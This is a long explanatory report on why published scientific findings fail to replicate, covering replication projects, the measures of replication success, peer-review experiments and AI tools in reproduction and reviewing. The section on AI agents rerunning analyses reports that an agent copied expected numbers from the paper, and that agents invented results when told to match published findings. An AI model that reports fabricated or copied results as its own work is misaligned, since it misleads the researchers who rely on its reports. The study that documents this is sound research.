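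Real papers usually fall somewhere between copies and independent tests. Suppose the later analyses use new data but share a flaw with the first, such as a faulty measure of sleep, and the flaw makes a false claim test positive half the time. Because a true claim tests positive 80% of the time, each later positive multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.6 (80% divided by 50%). All three positives together raise the claim's probability to 68%.

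Chauhan's own numbers provide weaker support than this arithmetic does. She defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, she subtracts 36%, the share of 100 studies that one large project replicated, from 92%. A true finding can fail to replicate, so this may overstate the gap. She then multiplies assumed biases of 1.4 in retrieval, 1.3 in writing and 1.2 in automated evaluation to conclude that AI systems could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. Nobody has measured those three biases in a working system. Chauhan presents them as rough estimates and says that the evidence for replication laundering is structural rather than direct.

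There is better evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same 1,000 items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

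These tests covered judgement and question answering. They show that a second model's approval adds little to the first's, but not that AI-run experiments are equally dependent. If three agents built on the same model each recruit new volunteers for a trial of evening walks, chance affects each sample separately, so their agreement is evidence, although they may still share a bad design. If all three reanalyse one public dataset, their agreement mostly shows that the calculation is repeatable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or an upstream tool.

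To avoid counting the same evidence twice, readers need to know where each result came from. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing AI scientists' reasoning, intermediate data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can audit them. Chauhan proposes that AI systems disclose which literature they drew on, and gives the example of a system that keeps its own reports out of later searches until a person has audited them. Such records would make repeated evidence easier to spot, though someone would still have to check the records. Duede and Evans's point about connected laboratories also applies to human researchers, who seldom disclose how much their methods draw on one another's.

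### Cheap negative results

AI could also make the canon more reliable. Writing up a failed experiment takes time and earns little credit, but a language model can draft the paper in minutes. If that raised the share of negative results that researchers publish from 10% to 30%, the share of false claims canonised would fall from 42% to 1% in the left-hand column of the table. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, adds that language models also make negative results easier to find. Leaving failures unpublished made sense, he argues, when finding a report of one took longer than repeating the experiment, but language models can search far more of the literature than any person can.

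Writing time may be a smaller obstacle than journals' reluctance to accept null results, however. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, included researchers who thought their null results were important to share but had never tried to publish any. Of these, 69% were concerned that journals were unlikely to accept them. Lee cites a comparison in which standard psychology papers reported positive results 96% of the time, against 44% for registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, but the gap is large. Language models do not change what editors accept, but researchers could post drafts as preprints, which Nissen and colleagues think might make negative results visible enough.

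Early evidence does not show AI supplying the missing negative results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 language models the research puzzles from scientists' own preprints and asked for hypotheses. The scientists had predicted that an effect was absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. The 2016 model depends on reports of failed tests, which are different from predictions that an effect is absent. But Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, and it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, because researchers may have moved towards large datasets, where tests have more power and null results are rarer.

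Publishing more negative results would also help less if AI raised the actual false-positive rate. An agent that tries many analyses and writes up the ones that work raises that rate and moves the field into the right-hand column, where 80% of false claims still become accepted as facts even when 30% of negative results are published.

Careless negative results can lead a field to reject true claims. Suppose agents run tests with only 20% power, but readers assume 80%. Even a true claim then produces four negative results for every positive one. Under the model's update rule, the claim drifts towards rejection once agents publish more than about 44% of their negative results. Lee warns that publishing many low-effort failure reports could be worse than leaving failures unreported, as happens now. Lee proposes separating failures of method from sound experiments that found nothing, which would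 help only if readers could tell the two apart.

### What the models leave out

Scientists test many claims by using them. If a published melting point is wrong, chemists who rely on it will get strange results even if none of them tries to replicate it. Nissen and colleagues treat each claim as independent in their model, but they note that real claims depend on one another, so a false one eventually contradicts other findings and forces researchers to re-examine it. Results that settle such a conflict are easier to publish than ordinary negative results.

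Practical use can also make a false claim look true. According to the press release, the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported in the 1950s that bacteria could not survive in the human stomach. Antacids relieved ulcers, which seemed to confirm that stomach chemistry caused them, and the field accepted that explanation as fact. Palmer's methods could not have detected *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to cause ulcers, and the field took about half a century to correct the error.

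Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Researchers may abandon a false claim that keeps producing mixed results, leaving it neither canonised nor rejected. They may also need less evidence to discard a claim than to accept it. Many results also have a direction. If evening walks have no effect on sleep, some published false positives will show longer sleep and others shorter, and researchers conducting a systematic review should notice that they point both ways.

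Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to small-scale facts, the kind a field settles after one or two dozen studies. Major claims, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer, rest on far more research and have survived well-funded attempts to discredit them.

The model may overstate the amount of testing, since it assumes that teams keep testing a claim until belief reaches a threshold. When a field produces far more claims than it can replicate, most will get one published positive result and no second test. Belief in a long-shot claim would then stay at 46%, and whether anyone treated the claim as a fact would depend on how readers cited it.

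## Replication projects: how many published findings hold up

Several large projects have repeated samples of published social science studies with new data, and about half of the findings held up. These projects give the most direct estimate of how far to trust a single positive result, though the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication.

### The SCORE programme

The newest and broadest project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For the replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 well-known journals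 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers, all of them positive results, by collecting new data or using existing data that the original study had not used. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Counting each paper once, 49.3% of the findings replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect with the same pattern. In 40% of cases the replication found no significant effect, and in about 10% it found a significant effect that contradicted the original. If an effect does not exist, chance produces a significant result in the opposite direction only about 2.5% of the time, so some of these contradictions probably reflect real differences between the populations, settings or datasets.

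The replication rate can differ from the share of findings that are true, because a false finding replicates by luck about 2.5% of the time and a true one can fail if the replication has too little power. If the replications had 99.6% power to detect every true effect, a 49.3% success rate would mean that about 48% of the original findings were true. But true effects are often smaller than published ones, which lowers the power. At 75% power, the same success rate would mean that about 65% were true.

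The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical relationship explained about 1% of the variation in an outcome instead of about 6%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams replicated only positive results, which tend to be exaggerated.

Replication success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but those samples were small (24 and 13 papers), and the differences between fields could be due to chance. The rate in psychology, the field most associated with failed replications, was 49%.

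Tyner and colleagues started replications of 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Which papers they replicated depended largely on cost and on finding willing researchers, and nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate more or less often than cheap ones. The papers predate chatbots that can write a competent manuscript, so the success rate describes the literature before any surge in AI-written papers.

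### Psychology, *Nature* and *Science*, and cancer biology

A smaller project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), found a lower replication rate and made such rates famous. It replicated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Teams usually repeated the last experiment in a paper, using the original materials where they could get them. Of the 97 original results that were positive, 35 (36%) replicated. About 89 should have replicated if all 97 had been true and accurately measured. Effects in the replications were on average half their original size. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

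Original findings were more likely to replicate if they had smaller p-values and less likely if raters considered them surprising. The replication team's experience made little difference. These are correlations among 100 studies, but they fit the principle that a surprising claim, having a lower prior probability, needs stronger evidence.

*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports replications of 21 experiments published between 2010 and 2015 in the two journals, which are among the most selective in the world. Because the original effects might have been exaggerated, the team designed the first round of data collection to have 90% power to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size. If that round failed to replicate the finding, they collected enough additional data to detect an effect half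 the original size. Thirteen of the 21 findings (62%) replicated, with effects averaging about 74% of their original size. The effects in the other eight averaged close to zero.

One of the eight failures would have counted as a success, bringing the total to 14, if the team had followed the project's rules. The original study reported that people rated a candidate more highly when they read the CV on a heavier clipboard. The first round of data confirmed this, so the team should have stopped there. But someone ran the analysis without all the participants and got a non-significant result, so the team collected more data. The effect was no longer significant in the combined data.

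Laboratory biology proved much harder to check. *Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology* set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but finished 50 from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis et al., 2021) explains why. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments, and no paper described its experiments in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them without asking the authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no help or did not reply.

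*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the project's main results, from 50 experiments covering 158 effects. Among the positive effects that could be compared numerically, 40% replicated on at least three of five measures, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Null results replicated more often (12 of 15). In the commentary *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine for deciding which treatments should go on to clinical trials. The project suggests that the machine recommends many treatments it shouldn't. Kane and Kimmelman add that nobody knows how often it rejects treatments that work, and that a stricter machine would reject more of them.

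### Why the measure of success matters

There is no agreed test of whether a study replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to the SCORE results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table compares four measures that the psychology project also used.

| Measure of success | Psychology (2015) | SCORE (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the same direction | 36% | 49% |
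| The original effect size lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 29% |
| The researchers judge that the finding replicated | 39% | 51% |
| The effect is significant when the original and replication are pooled | 68% | 75% |

Pooling gives the highest rates because it includes the original study, which was positive. It is a fair test only if the original result was not selected for being positive. The confidence interval test can be too strict. A larger replication has a narrower interval, so an original estimate that is somewhat too high falls outside it more often, even if the effect is real. SCORE's replications were much larger than the psychology project's, which may explain why SCORE's rate is lower on this test but higher on the other three.

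One experiment that Camerer and colleagues replicated passed one test of replication and failed another. The original study found that groups harvesting a shared resource in a game earned more when their members could communicate, with a correlation of 0.63. The replication found a correlation of 0.34 with a p-value of 0.025, so the finding passed on statistical significance. It failed on the replication Bayes factor, which compares how well the new data fit an effect like the original with how well they fit no effect. The data strongly favoured no effect because the replication result was so much smaller than the original. Communication probably does help groups, though by much less than the original study reported.

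A replication of a finding about contributions to a common pot, with 2,136 participants, found no significant effect (p = 0.23). When the replication was pooled with the original study, the effect was significant (p = 0.038), but not after Camerer and colleagues switched to a different standard test (p = 0.066).

Which measure to use depends on the decision. A theorist may only need to know whether evening walks lengthen sleep at all, which a significance test addresses. A doctor deciding whether to recommend the walks needs to know whether they add 22 minutes of sleep or 3.

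In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, none of the methods reliably showed whether a finding had replicated. When the analysis pooled each original study with its replication and corrected for bias in the original, it found an effect in 59% to 81% of pairs. The pooled estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size than to the original's. SCORE's figure of "about half" is therefore a better guide to how often replications reach significance than to how many of the effects exist.

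### The dispute over the psychology project

Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson sharply criticized the psychology project in a 2016 comment in *Science*, arguing that its data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They said some replications differed too much from the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

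Gilbert and his co-authors also argued that one replication per study was too few. An earlier project, Many Labs, had about 36 laboratories repeat each of a small set of findings, and 85% of the findings replicated when it pooled their data. Gilbert's group calculated that judging each laboratory's result separately, with the confidence interval test, would have given a success rate of only 34%. By that standard, the psychology project's 47% was not unusually low. Finally, the group noted that the psychology project's replications succeeded 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the design, and 15% of the time otherwise.

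Members of the Open Science Collaboration replied in the same issue that these calculations relied on a misreading of confidence intervals and on causal conclusions drawn from selected correlations. For example, researchers who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a replication of it. The Collaboration members concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either.

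Random differences between laboratories also cannot explain why the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs, since chance should make the replication effect larger about as often as smaller. Exaggeration in the original studies can explain this, but an exaggerated effect may still be real. The critics were partly right here, because a 36% success rate does not mean that 64% of the findings were false.

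A later project, Many Labs 5, tested the argument about endorsement. It took ten of the replications that the original authors had objected to beforehand, revised the designs with expert review, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. For these ten findings at least, poor replication designs were not the main reason the correlations were smaller.

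### Predicting which findings will fail

Specialists can often tell in advance which findings will replicate. Before replicating the *Nature* and *Science* studies, Camerer and colleagues gave researchers and doctoral students tokens to bet on the results. Participants used the tokens to buy shares that paid out if a given study replicated, so a share's final price was roughly the group's estimate of the probability. In the version of the market that covered both rounds of data collection, the average price implied that 63% of the studies would replicate, and 62% did. Prices ranged from 23% to 96%, and their rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.84. A survey of the same people did almost as well, at 0.76. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the failures were not due to chance alone.

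With only 21 studies, the true correlation could be much lower or higher. The traders were also volunteers who could read each replication plan and see the original p-value and sample size. Still, if researchers can spot doubtful findings from the published paper, reviewers could presumably have spotted many of them.

Prediction markets take time and people to run, so researchers have tried to automate the forecasts. Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi reported in 2020 that a machine-learning model trained on the text of replicated papers predicted the outcomes of other replications with 65% to 78% accuracy, about as well as the markets. The model's predictions were more accurate when based on a paper's wording than on its reported statistics.

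A public competition tested newer automated methods more strictly. Teams assigned each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers used the Brier score to compare these forecasts with actual replications (Tyner, 2026, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*). The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

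| | Claims | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| Round 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| Round 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The forecasts in the last two rounds were informative but too unreliable to replace a replication. In the third round, a reader who trusted only the top-rated claims would have been wrong roughly 40% of the time, and the methods were most overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The scores also make the methods look better than they are, because they use each team's best set of predictions. Forecasts like these would be more useful for deciding which claims to replicate first than which to believe.

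### What happens to a finding after it fails

A failed replication can protect a field only if researchers notice it. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations to papers retested by replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to a failed finding acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. This would fit the case of an editor who accepts only surprising claims and ends up publishing mostly false ones.

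Other studies found weaker evidence for the citation gap. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found that papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature about as quickly as those that replicated. In the psychology project, a measure of importance that included citations had only a slight negative correlation with replication (−0.11). Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's comparison is also observational, and popular topics may attract both more citations and less careful work.

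Researchers agree more that a failed replication has little effect on how often the original study is cited. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 of the original papers from the psychology project and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication. The proposal to publish interesting findings first and replicate them later depends on readers to stop relying on the ones that fail, and so far most have not.

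Some researchers may cite a study without knowing that others have tried to replicate it. *Making Replications Count*, a project of the open-science network FORRT, offers a browser extension that shows known replications next to a paper in search results. The network has also designed a randomised trial that notifies preprint authors when someone has tried to replicate a study they cite. If ignorance is the main obstacle to correcting citations, the notified authors should revise theirs more often than the others.

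### AI agents that rerun published analyses

Reproducing a study takes far less work than replicating it, yet people often fail to get the published numbers. In SCORE, researchers precisely reproduced about half of the claims they tried to reproduce, according to the Center for Open Science. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, because many authors had not documented how they cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed variables.

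AI agents now do the routine part of this work well. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks, such as finding a particular coefficient. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Both ran on models from early 2026, so newer versions may do better.

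Most of the gap came from untidy code. Authors had used file paths that existed only on their own computers, left out required software packages or used outdated versions. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex produced no answer for 18% of tasks. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong.

The more worrying errors came on ten tasks that were impossible to reproduce because data or code were missing. The right answer was to report this, and Claude Code did so every time when it had only the files. When it also had the published paper, it got 63% of these tasks right, because it sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose those closest to the published result, much as a p-hacking researcher might. Claude Code got 70% of the impossible tasks right and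 Codex got 60%, and the wrong answers again included invented results. An agent checking a paper should therefore not see the paper's results until it has finished.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but no code or results, and the agents had to write the analysis themselves. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original. This excludes the 12% to 33% of coefficients that the agents never produced. But guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The best agent's estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time.

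Many of the errors came from the papers. One paper did not say which code in the dataset stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed wrong and another guessed right. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the discrepancies, and it most often attributed them to descriptions that were incomplete or did not match the code. People audited a sample of these verdicts and confirmed two-thirds. When the same agent analysed the same paper again, between 25% and 32% of its coefficients changed by more than the original study's margin of error, so a single failed AI reproduction is weak evidence that a paper is wrong.

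### What AI reproductions leave unchecked

The success rates apply only to papers that other people had already reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues dropped papers whose code did not work, and Kohler and colleagues used papers that human teams had verified. Neither trial tested agents on a random sample of the literature, where the raw data or the cleaning steps are often missing.

Reproduction cannot correct for an unlucky sample, so confirming the reported numbers in every paper from the long-shot batch would still leave its 47.5 false positives. An agent also would not discover from the sleep researcher's final dataset that she had measured morning mood and left it out, or that someone had made up the measurements.

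Agents could do more if they could find existing data that the original study had not used. In SCORE, 66 of the 164 papers were replicated with such data, and these replications succeeded about as often as those that collected new data (51% against 48%). Kohler and colleagues describe a benchmark from Nguyen and colleagues in which agents look for such data and test the original hypothesis on it. If agents become reliable at this, a field that has funding for thirty replications a year could check many more of the claims that can be tested with existing records, though claims like the one about evening walks would still need volunteers.

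## Experiments on reviewers, human and AI

When nobody has replicated a finding, readers depend heavily on the judgement of its peer reviewers. Experimenters have tested whether reviewers agree by sending one paper to several sets of them, whether they notice errors by planting some in manuscripts, and whether they recognise important work by following papers for years after the decision. Noticing errors protects a field from a flood of interesting but false results, and recognising important work lets reviewers find it among many true but trivial ones. Reviewers may reliably agree with one another without being able to do either.

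### One paper, two committees

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where volunteers score each submission and a senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs the scores and recommends a decision. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS picked about 10% of its 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment as the conference's chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the outcome.

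| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 36% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee also accepted | 51% | 49% |

Two committees that each accepted 23.5% of papers at random would agree on about 64% of them, mostly because both would reject them. Agreement between the 2021 committees was about a third of the way from that level to 100%. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if another committee had chosen them.

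Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected quality that reviewers agreed on, and the other half reflected individual reviewers' opinions. In their simulations, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, but each one helped less than the one before.

The 2021 analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. For a rough calculation, suppose the two committees' average scores follow bell curves with the 2021 correlation of 0.59. When a conference accepts 23% of papers, a second committee would accept about 51% of those papers, close to the 2021 result. The overlap falls to 38% if the conference accepts 10%, and to 30% if it accepts 5%. A conference with a fixed number of places and five times as many submissions would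 therefore choose much more arbitrarily, even if its reviewers were as careful as before.

Reviewers have not clearly become less consistent as submissions have grown. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and the trend is hard to interpret because more authors withdrew papers before a decision.

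More agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would agree almost perfectly without evaluating the research.

### Planted errors

Experimenters test whether reviewers notice mistakes by inserting known errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three such papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

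The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error may lead reviewers to reject a paper, or sceptical reviewers may look harder for errors.

*The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 test by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real manuscripts in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

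Several reviewers find more errors than one. If every error were equally easy to spot, three independent reviewers as good as the *BMJ*'s would together find about 5.7 of the nine errors in the first paper. They would find fewer in practice, because some errors are harder to spot and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Even perfect reviewers could not make a long-shot literature reliable. In the long-shot batch with 10% bias, only 23% of positive findings are true. If every biased result left one visible error in the manuscript, and a journal rejected any paper in which a reviewer found it, one reviewer as good as the *BMJ*'s would raise the share of true findings to 27%, three would raise it to about 33%, and a perfect reviewer to 46%. The remaining false findings would be due to chance, and their manuscripts would contain no error. Assuming that bias always leaves a visible error is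 generous, because an omitted analysis leaves none.

These trials may not reflect ordinary reviewing. *The present and future of peer review* cautions that experimental conditions can differ from the real world, particularly when reviewers know they are in an experiment. If knowing this made them more careful than usual, ordinary reviewers miss even more than those in the trials did.

### Famous names and positive results

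Reviewers also check some manuscripts less closely than others. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, one reporting that a treatment worked and the other reporting no difference, and 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each judged one version. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, reports that reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both.

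Reviewers found half as many errors in the positive version. They could reasonably prefer that version because doctors can act on it, but that would not explain the difference. The result suggests that reviewers are least critical of the kind of findings that would make up a flood of interesting but uncertain results. It also adds to publication bias, because the same study faces a stricter review when it finds no effect.

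An author's reputation can have a similar effect. Kanu Okike and colleagues gave reviewers for an orthopaedic journal a fabricated manuscript that contained five subtle errors and supposedly came from two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. HealthDay (2016) reported that reviewers who saw the names were more likely to accept the paper than those who did not.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a real submission to measure how an author's fame affects reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The journal's editor invited about 3,300 people to review it. Some of those who agreed saw only Inoua's name on the manuscript, some saw only Smith's, and some saw neither. The table shows the recommendations of about 100 reviewers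 in each group, all of whom had accepted an invitation that named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

An editor who rejected the paper whenever at least two of three such reviewers advised it would reject it 72% of the time under Inoua's name and 13% of the time under Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for novelty and for how well the data supported the conclusions. A distinguished record is some evidence that a claim is true, so it may reasonably raise a reader's prior, but it has no bearing on whether the data in a particular manuscript support its conclusions.

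The experiment used one paper at one journal, and the penalty for being unknown was less certain than the advantage of being famous. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant. People who replied to the invitation were also more likely to agree to review if it named Smith (38.5%) than if it named Inoua (28.5%).

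The bias matters in both kinds of flood. Editors with too many manuscripts will be tempted to look at the names first, which won't help them catch a famous author's error or find an unknown author's important result.

### Predicting which papers will matter

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and its citations (on a log scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

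Results from later conferences are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found correlations between scores and citations of 0.085 for papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021 and 2022, 0.103 for NeurIPS 2023 and 0.163 for ICLR 2021. Even at the highest correlation, scores accounted for less than 3% of the variation in citations.

Reviewers probably know more than these figures suggest. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and scores that barely vary cannot predict much, just as height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players get the most points. Citations are also a poor measure of importance, since papers on popular topics are cited more.

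A better test is to ask reviewers directly about importance. In 2014, NeurIPS had them mark whether a paper might have a major impact or was unlikely to, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. The two committees also agreed less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about overall quality (0.55). Reviewers would therefore be less reliable at sorting many sound papers by importance than at judging their quality.

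Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. If so, confidence will become a weaker predictor as language models make every manuscript clear.

Authors may know more than reviewers about which of their papers matter. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared citations with authors' own rankings of their submissions. Accepted papers that their authors had ranked high averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months, about twice as many as accepted papers ranked low. The ratio was about the same among rejected papers, where those ranked high averaged 12.4 citations, almost as many as accepted papers ranked low. Authors may promote their favourites more, which would account for some of the gap.

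In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors disagreed about the quality of their joint papers, and authors disagreed with reviewers. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* concludes that judging quality may be a task "with no objectively right answer". Whether a proof contains an error or a randomisation was biased does have a right answer, so better reviewing can more reliably improve the detection of falsehood than judgements of importance.

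### The case for AI reviewers

Many reviewers already use language models to draft their reviews, with or without permission. Two conferences have openly tested AI assistance in peer review. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. A system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

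Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Some reviews in the half selected for feedback got none, usually because they were already good, but the rate is still 22% if those are counted as unrevised. In a blind comparison, machine-learning researchers found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviewers who received feedback were also more likely to change their scores after hearing from the authors.

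The trial is good evidence that AI feedback makes human reviewers do more work, but weak evidence about the decisions. The designers kept the system from raising new criticisms, so it would not have alerted a reviewer who had missed a fatal error.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting: an AI system wrote one review, labelled as AI-written, for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the conference had to recruit over 28,000 reviewers and chairs. The system examined a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Producing all the reviews took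 less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The AI reviews contained no scores, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey, authors, reviewers and chairs rated individual reviews on scales from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their biggest advantage, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also rated the AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22). Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

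The survey measured opinions of the reviews, and respondents knew which ones were AI-written. Authors chose whether to respond, and they submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews for 22,977 papers. They may also have found it easier to like a review that could not recommend rejection. Biswas and colleagues measured detection directly by planting flaws in published papers. Their system caught substantially more of these flaws than a language model that had only been asked for a review, but this comparison does not show how either would perform against human reviewers.

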